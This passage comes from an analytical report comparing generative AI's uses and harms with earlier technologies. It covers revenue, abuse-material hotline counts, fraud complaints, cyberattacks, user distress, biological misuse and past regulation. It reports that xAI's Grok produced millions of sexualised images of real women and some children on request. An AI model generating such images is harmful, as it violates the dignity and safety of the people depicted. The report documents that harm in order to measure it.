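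Nudification sites, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, appear to earn less. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 of them and estimated that 18 had taken in between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months. It based the estimate on the sites' prices, the traffic they sent to payment companies and a guess at how many visitors paid. At that rate, the 18 sites would take in $5 million to $37 million a year, or at most 0.08 per cent of the total. The estimate excludes sales through the messaging app Telegram.

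General chatbots may earn more from companionship than specialist apps do. Dividing ChatGPT's consumer revenue in proportion to messages would attribute about $170 million a year to the 1.9 per cent about relationships and personal reflection, and about $36 million to the 0.4 per cent for games and role-play. Most of those messages may not involve a simulated companion, and paying customers may use ChatGPT differently from other users. Even so, counting only specialist apps could easily miss much of the market.

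Filling these gaps would be unlikely to make sexual and companion services rank first in spending. The estimates for companion apps and nudification sites total less than $160 million. Uncounted services would have to earn more than 20 times that amount to match the $4 billion spent on coding tools.

### Military contracts

In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Spread evenly over two years, the full $800 million would be $400 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the $49 billion. That is far below the American government's share of early integrated-circuit sales.

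These contracts cover only part of military use. American intelligence agencies publish their total budgets but not what they spend on AI, and other governments may disclose even less. Some of the money goes through contractors. Palantir, for example, has offered Claude to defence and intelligence agencies inside its own software. The four contracts therefore set a minimum for the number of deals but not for the money paid, because the department could spend less than the $200 million ceiling.

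If AI is defined broadly enough to include autonomous systems, planned military spending exceeds spending on coding tools. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract for Maven, a system that helps analysts find targets, to almost $1.3 billion through 2029. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, over three times Menlo's figure for coding tools. Most of that was for drones and other vehicles rather than generative AI.

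### Which use earns the most

Coding brings in the most money of any use of generative AI that companies sell separately. General assistants earn more, but each subscription pays for many uses. Menlo put business spending on these assistants at $7.2 billion, and adding the consumer total gives about $19 billion. If that money were divided like ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, practical guidance would account for about $5.6 billion and writing for about $4.6 billion. Coding would come to $4.8 billion, counting both its separate sales and its small share of the assistants' revenue.

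That calculation would put practical guidance narrowly first, but it leaves out the $12.5 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spent on model APIs, much of it for coding. So coding is probably the leading use by revenue, though a different way of dividing subscriptions could change the order.

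## Abuse reports and incident records for AI

The evidence on harm comes from hotlines, police, AI developers, journalists and researchers who count abusive material, because usage logs and spending figures do not measure it.

### The 2019 count of deepfake videos

The best-known figure on harmful AI use comes from Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes*, published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The study, by a company that made detection software, counted 14,678 deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) online and found that 96 per cent were pornographic. The four leading sites for deepfake pornography had received about 134 million views. All the pornographic videos showed women, compared with 39 per cent of the other deepfakes the researchers analysed on YouTube, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

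The 96 per cent depends heavily on where Deeptrace looked. Tech Times (2019) reports that more than 13,000 of the videos were on nine sites that specialised in deepfake pornography, leaving fewer than 1,700 elsewhere. About 590 of the total were not pornographic. If none of those were on the nine sites, they made up roughly a third or more of the videos found elsewhere. The count also missed anything people shared privately, such as a fake video call made to defraud one person.

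The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), still gives 96 per cent as the share of online deepfake videos that are pornographic. If that figure comes from Deeptrace's count, it dates from a time when most deepfake tools needed about 250 pictures of the victim.

Pornography can dominate deepfake videos and still be a tiny share of AI use, because hardly any AI use produces a deepfake. Suppose that one AI request in 10,000 does, and that 96 per cent of those deepfakes are pornographic. Pornographic deepfakes would then account for

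0.0001 × 0.96 = 0.000096

of all requests, or just under 0.01 per cent. If people sent AI models another billion homework questions a day, this share would fall and the 96 per cent would stay the same.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Users of the social network X can ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photograph, and Grok's account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025 many users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

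Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual.

| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

These results are closer than they look. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81 per cent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Women in minimal clothing therefore appeared in about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the *Times* estimate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got a higher figure partly because it included men and children. It also counted swimwear as sexual, so some of the images it counted may have been fairly innocent.

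The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000, based on a total of 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the same total. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

None of these estimates gives the number of victims, since users could make many images of one person. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the campaign group did not look at users' requests, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

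Researchers could count the images only because Grok posted them publicly. On 8 January X began limiting image creation to paying users, and about a week later it barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The public count could therefore have fallen much further than the abuse did.

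For about two weeks, sexualised images were probably the largest category of pictures on Grok's X account, but they were a tiny part of AI use. Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day, or roughly one for every 10,000 messages people sent to ChatGPT in mid-2025. The number was nevertheless very large by the standards of earlier deepfake sites. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for such material, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

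Surveys are a better way to count victims. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said someone had made a fake intimate image of them. The true share could be higher, because some victims never find out, or lower, because some people may wrongly suspect that a fake exists.

Public incident databases are much less useful for measuring scale. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases from news coverage, so it misses harms that journalists never hear about. One entry can also cover millions of images, as the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) does. Its AI-written summary describes all three million images as non-consensual, which the campaign group's method could not establish. The database has recorded sharply more incidents involving AI-generated content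 since 2021, but greater press interest in AI may explain part of that rise.

### Hotline reports of child abuse images

American technology companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also takes reports from the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows that reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Very few of the 2025 reports concerned someone who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images.

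| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, which contained no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or engaging with abuse files through AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but no information on how the person used it | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, found by other companies | over 12,000 |
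| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Amazon had been checking data collected to train AI models for matches with known abuse images. In the first half of 2025 it sent 380,000 reports, none of which involved AI-generated material, according to a blog post from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, which produced many false positives. Amazon's reports were therefore evidence about what was in the training data and not about how people used AI.

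Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, roughly 2 per cent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The true share could be higher, because companies often fail to label AI material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies had marked only about 11,000.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, examines material that the public reports or its own analysts find. Of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025, 4,586 (1 per cent) were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The hotline received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material that year, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is a smaller share, about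 one in 600 of the 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds given in the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*.

AI-generated videos increased much faster than these totals. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that AI-generated images and videos together rose 14 per cent, to 8,029. Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell by about a third. Of the AI-generated videos, 65 per cent were in the most serious legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other abuse videos.

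Hotlines cannot detect images that offenders make on their own computers and never share. Victims' own reports reveal some of them. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software. In the United States, NCMEC reports that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025, and that the offender often had direct access to the child.

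### Fraud complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that victims of online crime sent to the bureau. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The FBI received just over a million complaints in total, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

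| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 626 | $19 million | $30,000 |
| Fake business emails | 135 | $30 million | $224,000 |

Investment fraud accounted for 71 per cent of the money lost. Extortion ranked second by number of complaints but accounted for hardly any of the losses. It can include threats to publish fake sexual images, so financial losses are a poor measure of what its victims suffer.

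The FBI adds the AI label when a complaint refers to AI, so its figures could be too low or too high. A victim who does not realise that a chatbot wrote the fraudster's messages will not mention AI. The FBI thinks this is common, because investment fraud of all kinds cost victims more than $8 billion. But the label would also cover a complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. The FBI has no comparable figures for earlier years, so nobody can work out a trend.

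If AI played some part in half of all investment fraud, the losses involved would be more than $4 billion. AI would have caused only some of those losses, since many of the fraudsters would have found victims without it.

### Developers' reports on cyberattacks and propaganda

AI developers publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports include only the cases that developers detect and choose to publish. Developers cannot observe attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

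Bengio and colleagues conclude from reports by AI developers and security companies that criminals and state-backed groups are using AI in real cyberattacks. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Criminals also sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers.

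It is much harder to show that AI has increased total harm. One security company reported that identity-based attacks, such as stealing passwords, rose by 32 per cent in the first half of 2025. Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes but was probably a secondary cause of the rise in data theft. Better detection could also explain some of the recorded increase.

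Propaganda is a clearer case of frequent attempts with little known effect. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda changed opinions by 21 percentage points, and real covert propaganda written by people changed them by 23. Outside the laboratory, a propagandist also has to get people to read the material. Developers who investigated influence operations that used their models found little evidence that the content spread widely. Only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, though moderators may fail to recognise some AI-generated content.

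### Users in distress

People who become dependent on a chatbot, or who talk to one during a mental health crisis, are not misusing it, so developers will not ban their accounts. The users themselves may have no reason to report anything. The public usually learns of such cases from news reports or lawsuits after someone has died.

Platform data cited by Bengio and colleagues indicate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people. Even a small error rate would change this estimate substantially. If the detection software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 350,000 of the 490,000 would be false alarms.

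The figure also doesn't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT, since some would have been in crisis anyway. Studies suggest that already vulnerable people tend to use AI more heavily, and that chatbots may then reinforce their delusions. Some studies of companion apps link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. Specialist mental health chatbots have produced small to moderate improvements in depression. Harm to some users is plausible and could be very serious, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people AI has made worse.

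### Severe harms that usage data cannot measure

The harms described so far have already happened, even where their scale is uncertain. For biological misuse, the evidence comes from tests of what models can do rather than from attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

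It is less clear how much this help would matter in practice. Early trials found that people with AI did little or no better than people with only the internet, but a more recent trial found a substantial advantage. Researchers generally have to use harmless substitute tasks for legal and safety reasons, and a novice who succeeds at those might still fail to obtain materials or do the real work.

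Usage logs cannot settle whether anyone is using AI to plan a biological attack. One person planning an attack would be invisible among billions of requests, and a legitimate virologist might ask the same things. Many specialised biological AI tools are also free to download, so no provider logs their use. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

A record without attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Statisticians use a "rule of three" for events that have not yet occurred. If there have been none in T years, the highest annual rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

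3 / T

If nobody has carried out an AI-assisted biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the true rate could still be as high as three attacks every four years. That limit assumes a constant rate, but models have become far more capable over that time.

### Comparing share of use with harm

In the table below, shares of use without a figure are rough judgements, because no provider publishes a log sorted by harm.

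| Harm | Likely share of AI use | Known victims | Severity | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Far below 1% | 2.2% of people in a ten-country survey, including any minors | High | Good for public images, poor for private ones |
| AI-generated child abuse images | Tiny | Over 275 identified by NCMEC in 2024–25 | Extreme | Good for what hotlines find, poor for the total |
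| Fraud | Unknown, probably small | 22,364 American complaints in 2025 | Average loss of $40,000 | Fair, but victims often cannot tell |
| Cyberattacks | Unknown, probably small | No reliable count | From minor to very high | Good that it happens, poor on AI's effect |
| Influence operations | Tiny | No reliable count | Usually slight for each person | Fair on attempts, poor on effects |
| Distress and dependence | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of acute crisis | Unknown | Up to death | Weak on cause |
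| Biological misuse | Close to zero | No known attack by December 2025 | Potentially mass death | Tests of models only |

The quality of the evidence depends more on how visible a harm is than on how serious it is. Grok's images are the best-measured case because the chatbot posted them on a public website, where anyone could count them. A family that loses its savings to a voice-cloning scam may never learn that AI was involved.

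## Does generative AI fit the historical pattern?

The popular account combines several claims, and a technology can fit some of them without fitting the rest. Splitting it into five propositions makes it easier to see which parts hold:

1. A sexual, criminal or military use came early.
2. That use was the most common.
3. It earned the most money.
4. Its share fell as the market grew.
5. The gravest later harms came from uses that had dominated early on.

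The table applies each proposition to the five older technologies and to AI. Where records give several totals, the marks are based on the broadest one. Pornography on the web therefore fails the revenue test, even though it led the narrower market for paid content.

| Technology | Came early | Most common | Earned the most | Share fell | Gravest later harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Supported | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
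| Video recorder | Supported | Contradicted | Unknown | Supported | Unknown |
| Early web | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Supported | Unknown |
| Cryptography | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Contradicted |
| Drones | Supported | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Generative AI | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown |

AI's results match the early web's in every column but one. They match those of cryptography and drones only in the first.

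### Reasons for the marks

Sexual, criminal or military uses came early in every case, though the evidence for print is thin. Printers were publishing the *Decameron*, Boccaccio's often bawdy collection of tales, by about 1470, and the indulgences printed in 1454 raised money for defence against the Ottomans. With generative AI, deepfake pornography appeared before ChatGPT. Because every technology fits this pattern, it does not help forecasters.

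Military use was the most common early use of cryptography and drones. Sex was not the most common early use in any of the six cases. Printers issued more theology and law than sexual material, owners of video recorders taped television, early web users sent email, and ChatGPT's users ask for advice, information and help with writing.

The revenue marks are less certain. The mark for cryptography rests largely on sales of one machine, the Enigma, and the mark for AI depends on excluding military drones and other autonomous systems. Nobody can divide the price of a video recorder between the programmes its owner taped and the adult films they bought. Too few printers' accounts survive to settle the question for print, although erotic books seem very unlikely to have earned more than religious ones.

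The first dominant uses of the video recorder, the web and cryptography later became a smaller share of their total use. The same happened with drones until about 2016, but the war in Ukraine then reversed the trend. For print, there is no early share to compare with a later one. OpenAI's figures don't report sexual use separately or cover ChatGPT's early months, so nobody knows whether the share of chatbot use that is sexual has fallen.

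The proposition about harm is the most relevant to safety and the hardest to test, partly because the answer depends on how broadly one defines a use. Drones fit if all military flying counts as one use, but not if their early use, target practice, counts separately. Print might fit if religion counts as one use, but nobody has measured how much Reformation pamphlets contributed to the wars that followed. Cryptography does not fit, because ransom gangs and hidden abuse sites are run by criminals, who were never its main users. Someone who blames encryption for wartime deaths could reasonably mark that cell unknown. Nobody seems to have compared the video recorder's harms, and AI's gravest harms may not have happened yet.

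The internet raises a further difficulty, because its dominant early use enabled harm without being harmful itself. Communications of the ACM's *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI* points out that the growth of email enabled phishing. Email was probably the most common early use of the internet, and fraud was a small part of it, but criminals went where the users already were. AI could follow the same course, since writing a scam message and writing an honest one both count as help with writing.

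### The choice of cases

Popular writers cite these five technologies because they are already famous for vice or war. The Independent claimed that pornographers had "unerringly picked winning media", citing VHS, Gutenberg's press and photography. A list of winners leaves out formats that pornographers used but the public abandoned, such as HD DVD. Several American adult studios released films on it in 2007, and it lost to Blu-ray a year later.

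Coopersmith studied only communication technologies that pornography had helped to spread. That selection suited his question, but it cannot show how often pornography mattered to technologies in general. American Heritage, drawing on his work, makes a narrower claim than the popular one. It says that every information technology since the printing press has produced pornography, but that pornography first demonstrably helped to sell one after the Second World War, when camera shops quietly rented out stag films, which encouraged people to buy projectors. By that standard, the printing press is not an example of pornography helping to sell a technology.

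The value of historical examples as evidence depends heavily on how they were chosen. If vice or war dominated the early use of only 12 of 60 well-known technologies, a writer could still present five examples that all fit the pattern, just as they could if the number were 48.

| How the writer chose the five | Chance that all five fit, if 12 of 60 do | Chance that all five fit, if 48 of 60 do |
|---|---|---|
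| At random | 0.015% | 31% |
| From memory, with fitting cases ten times as likely to come to mind | 14% | 88% |
| Because they fit | 100% | 100% |

If five cases were picked at random and all matched, they would favour the second history over the first by about 2,200 to 1. If the writer remembers matching cases more easily than others, the five matches favour it by only about 6 to 1. If the writer went looking for matches, the five show only that at least that many exist.

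The account also allows several ways to match. Suppose that sex, war, fraud and propaganda each have a 40 per cent chance of turning up among a technology's early uses, independently of one another. The chance that at least one turns up is

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

The chance that five randomly chosen technologies all had an early "vice or war" use would then be 50 per cent. If the writer had to name one category in advance, such as war, the chance would be only 1 per cent.

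### Technologies that the usual list leaves out

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley in England, and draining mines remained the main use of steam engines for decades. The engine wasted fuel, but colliery owners had plenty of cheap coal. This fits the threshold model, with mine owners as the niche buyers. Military technology contributed later, when James Watt needed accurate cylinders and John Wilkinson made them with a machine he had developed for boring cannon, but armies were not the customers for the engines.

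Electric arc lamps lit lighthouses, streets and large shops before homes had electric light. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station, which opened in Manhattan in 1882, supplied mostly offices and shops. Armed forces also adopted searchlights early, but these were a small part of electric lighting.

The telephone was at first mainly a business tool. The first commercial exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1878, and most of its early subscribers were shops, firms and professionals. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that American telephone companies promoted practical calls for decades and embraced social conversation only in the 1920s. American Heritage dates commercial phone sex to 1982, more than a century after Alexander Graham Bell's patent, when a regulator ended the telephone company's monopoly on recorded messages. By 1996 it was a $2 billion business and accounted for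 an estimated 1.5 per cent of international calls. People had surely used telephones to arrange sex long before 1982, but the industry emerged only after the rules changed, so its arrival had little to do with the telephone being new.

Early computers fit the popular account better. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate firing tables for artillery. UNIVAC's first customer, in 1951, was the US Census Bureau, although Communications of the ACM groups UNIVAC with ENIAC as machines built for work such as ballistics, weather prediction and code breaking. Also in 1951, the British catering company Lyons began using its own computer, LEO, to calculate the cost of its bakery goods, and soon used it for payroll too. Within about six years of ENIAC's completion, governments and businesses were using computers for clerical work.

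Of these four technologies, only the computer's first large use was military. One in four is not a reliable estimate, though, because these cases were also selected, for being well documented and largely absent from the popular list. A fairer test would start from a list compiled for another purpose. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Weapons were an obvious early use of bronze and iron, but the factory system has no obvious military or sexual first use. Nobody seems to have checked the first large use of every technology on the list.

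### How AI differs from the older technologies

Even a reliable historical pattern might not carry over to AI. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, so its first users were not limited to a niche of eager buyers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes AI's fast adoption in part to this ease of use and to AI's ability to run on devices and networks people already have.

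AI companies can also block some uses. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. The amount of sexual content in ChatGPT's logs therefore depends on OpenAI's rules as well as on what users want.

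Grok refused fewer sexual requests than other chatbots, and its flood of sexualised images led governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States to open investigations (The New York Times, 2026). Grok's users may not be typical, and many were copying requests they had seen others make publicly. Still, the episode makes a low share of such requests in another company's logs weaker evidence of low demand.

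A single chatbot also serves many purposes. Someone who wanted to watch pornography in 1978 had to buy a recorder and then a tape, and the tape left a separate sales record. A ChatGPT subscriber can ask about a rash, a spreadsheet and a divorce for the same fee. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first 28 days. That count is cumulative, so it overstates how varied their use is in any one month. But it suggests that someone's first use of a chatbot is a poor predictor of their later uses.

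AI has spread in years, while older technologies took decades. Appel and colleagues note that electricity needed more than 30 years to get from American cities to farm households, and that the personal computer needed about 20 years after 1981 to reach most homes. By August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI reported more than a billion users. An early niche has little time to dominate a market that grows this fast, and a count of uses can go out of date within months. For example, science made up more than half of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent through OpenAI's models in early 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues found that its share had fallen below 15 per cent by late 2025. Across all models, four-fifths of the "science" tokens concerned machine learning and AI, so even the early figure mostly did not reflect laboratory work.

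### The argument that forbidden demand has moved

Defenders of the historical analogy can argue that AI only looks different because the largest companies turn away people who want it for sexual or criminal purposes. Those people use open-weight models instead, so their activity is missing from the large companies' logs. The best evidence for this is that role-play makes up 52 per cent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. Closed models also lost much of their share of role-play during 2025, mostly to open-weight models from outside China, whose share rose from 22 to 43 per cent.

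Some businesses do serve this demand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a paid erotic role-play service that ran on renamed, uncensored open-weight models and charged about $20 to $100 a month. Its more expensive plans also offered GPT-4, so its customers had not entirely left the large companies' models. Users can be strongly attached to such services. *Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts that when the companion app Replika removed its erotic features, many users felt a real loss and the company reversed course.

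But the role-play visible on OpenRouter is small compared with ChatGPT use. Models from the ten largest open-weight developers accounted for about 34 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the 13 months to November 2025. If role-play made up 52 per cent of that throughout, it averaged about 45 billion tokens a day. At 2,000 tokens a request, that is about 22 million requests a day, less than 1 per cent of the 2.6 billion messages that people sent to ChatGPT each day in June 2025. If requests were longer, there would be fewer of them. To match practical guidance on ChatGPT alone, total role-play on open-weight models would have to be about 35 times the amount on OpenRouter.

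OpenRouter handles only part of this market, so the true total could easily be several times larger, but most role-play on OpenRouter did not carry the adult tag. *Me and My Bot* found that, in Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, fewer than 8 per cent of posts about relationships with the AI focused on sexual role-play, while roughly six times as many focused on companionship and a similar number on romance. Forum rules and embarrassment would lower that figure, and the researchers warn that it reflects what people post about, not what they do in private. Displacement is real, but it would have to be enormous to make sex the main use of generative AI.

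### The argument that AI began with ordinary work

Critics of the analogy can reply that people used a free, private and very flexible tool mostly to write, ask questions and get advice. Programmers used it for code and paid the most for it. These uses needed no special equipment and saved time immediately, so under the threshold model they would come first in a free product. Moral panic has exaggerated pornography's share before, as with the Internet in 1995.

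This argument's weak point is its starting date. People used generative AI before ChatGPT, and some of those uses fit the popular account. Deepfake videos spread from late 2017 and were mostly pornographic. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's early language models, introduced a filter in 2021 after players wrote sexual stories that broke OpenAI's rules. In the same year, though, programmers were trying GitHub's Copilot coding assistant and marketing firms were selling AI-written advertising copy. No usage log covers all these products, so nobody can rank their uses.

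The answer also depends on the kind of AI. Pornography dominated face-swapping video, which had few other uses that most people wanted. Chatbots were useful to nearly everyone, and sex was a minority use in every large set of logs where researchers measured it. The critics' claim that AI began as a tool for work is right about chatbots, which account for most consumer use, but too broad for the technology as a whole.

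### Claude's spread from coding to everyday tasks

Of the AI data, the figures for Claude come closest to the historical pattern, with specialised early uses giving way to everyday ones. Anthropic calls this shift a standard "adoption curve". The tasks whose users had the most experience included AI research, managing code and raising money for start-ups. Those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party. The average value of tasks on Claude.ai, measured by the wages of workers who normally do them, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

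Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. People in India used Claude at about a quarter of the rate that the country's working-age population would predict. Countries with heavier use had a more varied mix of uses. The researchers report the same tendency toward coding across low-use countries, although India's large software industry could explain its own figure equally well.

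The evidence for a trend over time is weaker. Coding's share of Claude.ai use barely changed, from 36 per cent in August 2025 to 35 per cent in February 2026. Anthropic also says that the share fell by 18 per cent over those months, which would have brought it to about 30 per cent, so the figures probably come from different samples or methods. Personal use has not clearly kept rising either. Anthropic's later figures average roughly 39 per cent across the week, slightly below February's 42 per cent, though the addition of Cowork may account for the difference.

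Claude's usage partly fits the historical pattern. A narrow group of early users seems to be giving way to a broader one, as happened with video recorders and the web. But the early users were programmers, and much of their use moved to the API instead of disappearing. On OpenRouter, usage shifted the other way during 2025, from a varied mix towards programming.

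## What happened when past safeguards targeted early uses

Governments and courts have often had to set rules for a new technology before anyone knew how it would later be used. Some rules dealt with the most common use at the time, and others with a rarer use that alarmed people.

### Licensing the press

In March 1485 Berthold of Henneberg, the Archbishop of Mainz, banned anyone in his province from translating books into German, or trading in such translations, without approval from university examiners in Mainz or Erfurt. Offenders faced excommunication, fines and the loss of their books. Kawohl notes in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* that the archbishop did not name any particular books. The order covered every subject, but he worried mainly about ordinary people reading scripture and the text of the Mass. He doubted that German had the words to convey their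 meaning.

The Bishop of Würzburg, who had the order printed, did not oppose printing itself and commissioned at least 17 broadsheets from his own printer. Although religion was a leading subject of print, the order dealt with a minority of what printers produced because most books were still in Latin.

The order as written would have missed most of Luther's early work, because the Ninety-Five Theses were in Latin and he wrote most of his German pamphlets himself rather than translating them. In 1487 Pope Innocent VIII issued a bull requiring approval before anyone printed any text in the archbishopric, according to Free Speech History's *First censorship of the press*. Enforcement was the larger problem. A printer in Augsburg, which was in the archbishop's province, issued German Bibles in 1487 and 1490. Examiners may have approved them, but thirty years later Augsburg's printers were also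 reprinting Luther in large numbers.

England controlled who could print and what they printed. From 1557 the Stationers' Company, the London printers' and booksellers' guild, had a near-monopoly on printing and could search for illegal presses. This system collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it. George Thomason, a London bookseller who tried to collect every new pamphlet, acquired about 700 items from 1641 and nearly 2,000 from 1642. Licensing had probably held output down, though people also had more to argue about as civil war approached. Parliament soon brought licensing back, then let it lapse for good in 1695, partly because of complaints about the Stationers' monopoly and delays to imported books.

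### The lawsuit over the video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony over home taping, which was the dominant use of the video recorder in the 1978 surveys. They wanted damages and an order to stop Sony selling the machine. An appeals court sided with them in 1981, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling five to four in 1984.

Writing for the majority, Stevens borrowed a principle from patent law. A company is not liable for its customers' unlawful copying if the product it sells is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". This test depends on what a product can do, not on which use is most common. Sport was only a small part of what owners recorded, but even this minor use could help Sony's case because the major leagues did not object to the taping.

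Justice Blackmun's dissent proposed a test that depended more on actual usage. Sony would escape liability if a significant portion of use was lawful, but might be liable if virtually all of it infringed copyright. The trial judge had declined to estimate the percentage, and Blackmun wanted to send the case back so the judge could estimate it. Better usage data could have decided the case under the dissent's test, but would have mattered less under the majority's.

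The studios could not have learned from either side's surveys how much they stood to gain from the video recorder. By 1990 home video brought in more money than cinemas. A ban might have cost the studios much of that income, although they could have settled for a royalty on each machine instead.

The Court later considered the case of Grokster, whose file-sharing software people mostly used to copy music and films illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court held the company liable in 2005 because it had encouraged copying, for example by marketing its software to users of Napster, a similar service. In March 2026 the Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated reports of illegal downloading. It ruled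 that a provider is liable only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to infringement.

The Congressional Research Service expects the Cox ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but warned that internet providers would now have little reason to act against repeat offenders. The Court's 1984 approach has therefore lasted, but copyright holders may not consider it a success.

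### Indecency online and section 230

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to someone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where minors could see it. The penalty was up to two years in prison. Civil-liberties groups, libraries and technology companies challenged the law, and three federal judges heard evidence about how people used the Internet.

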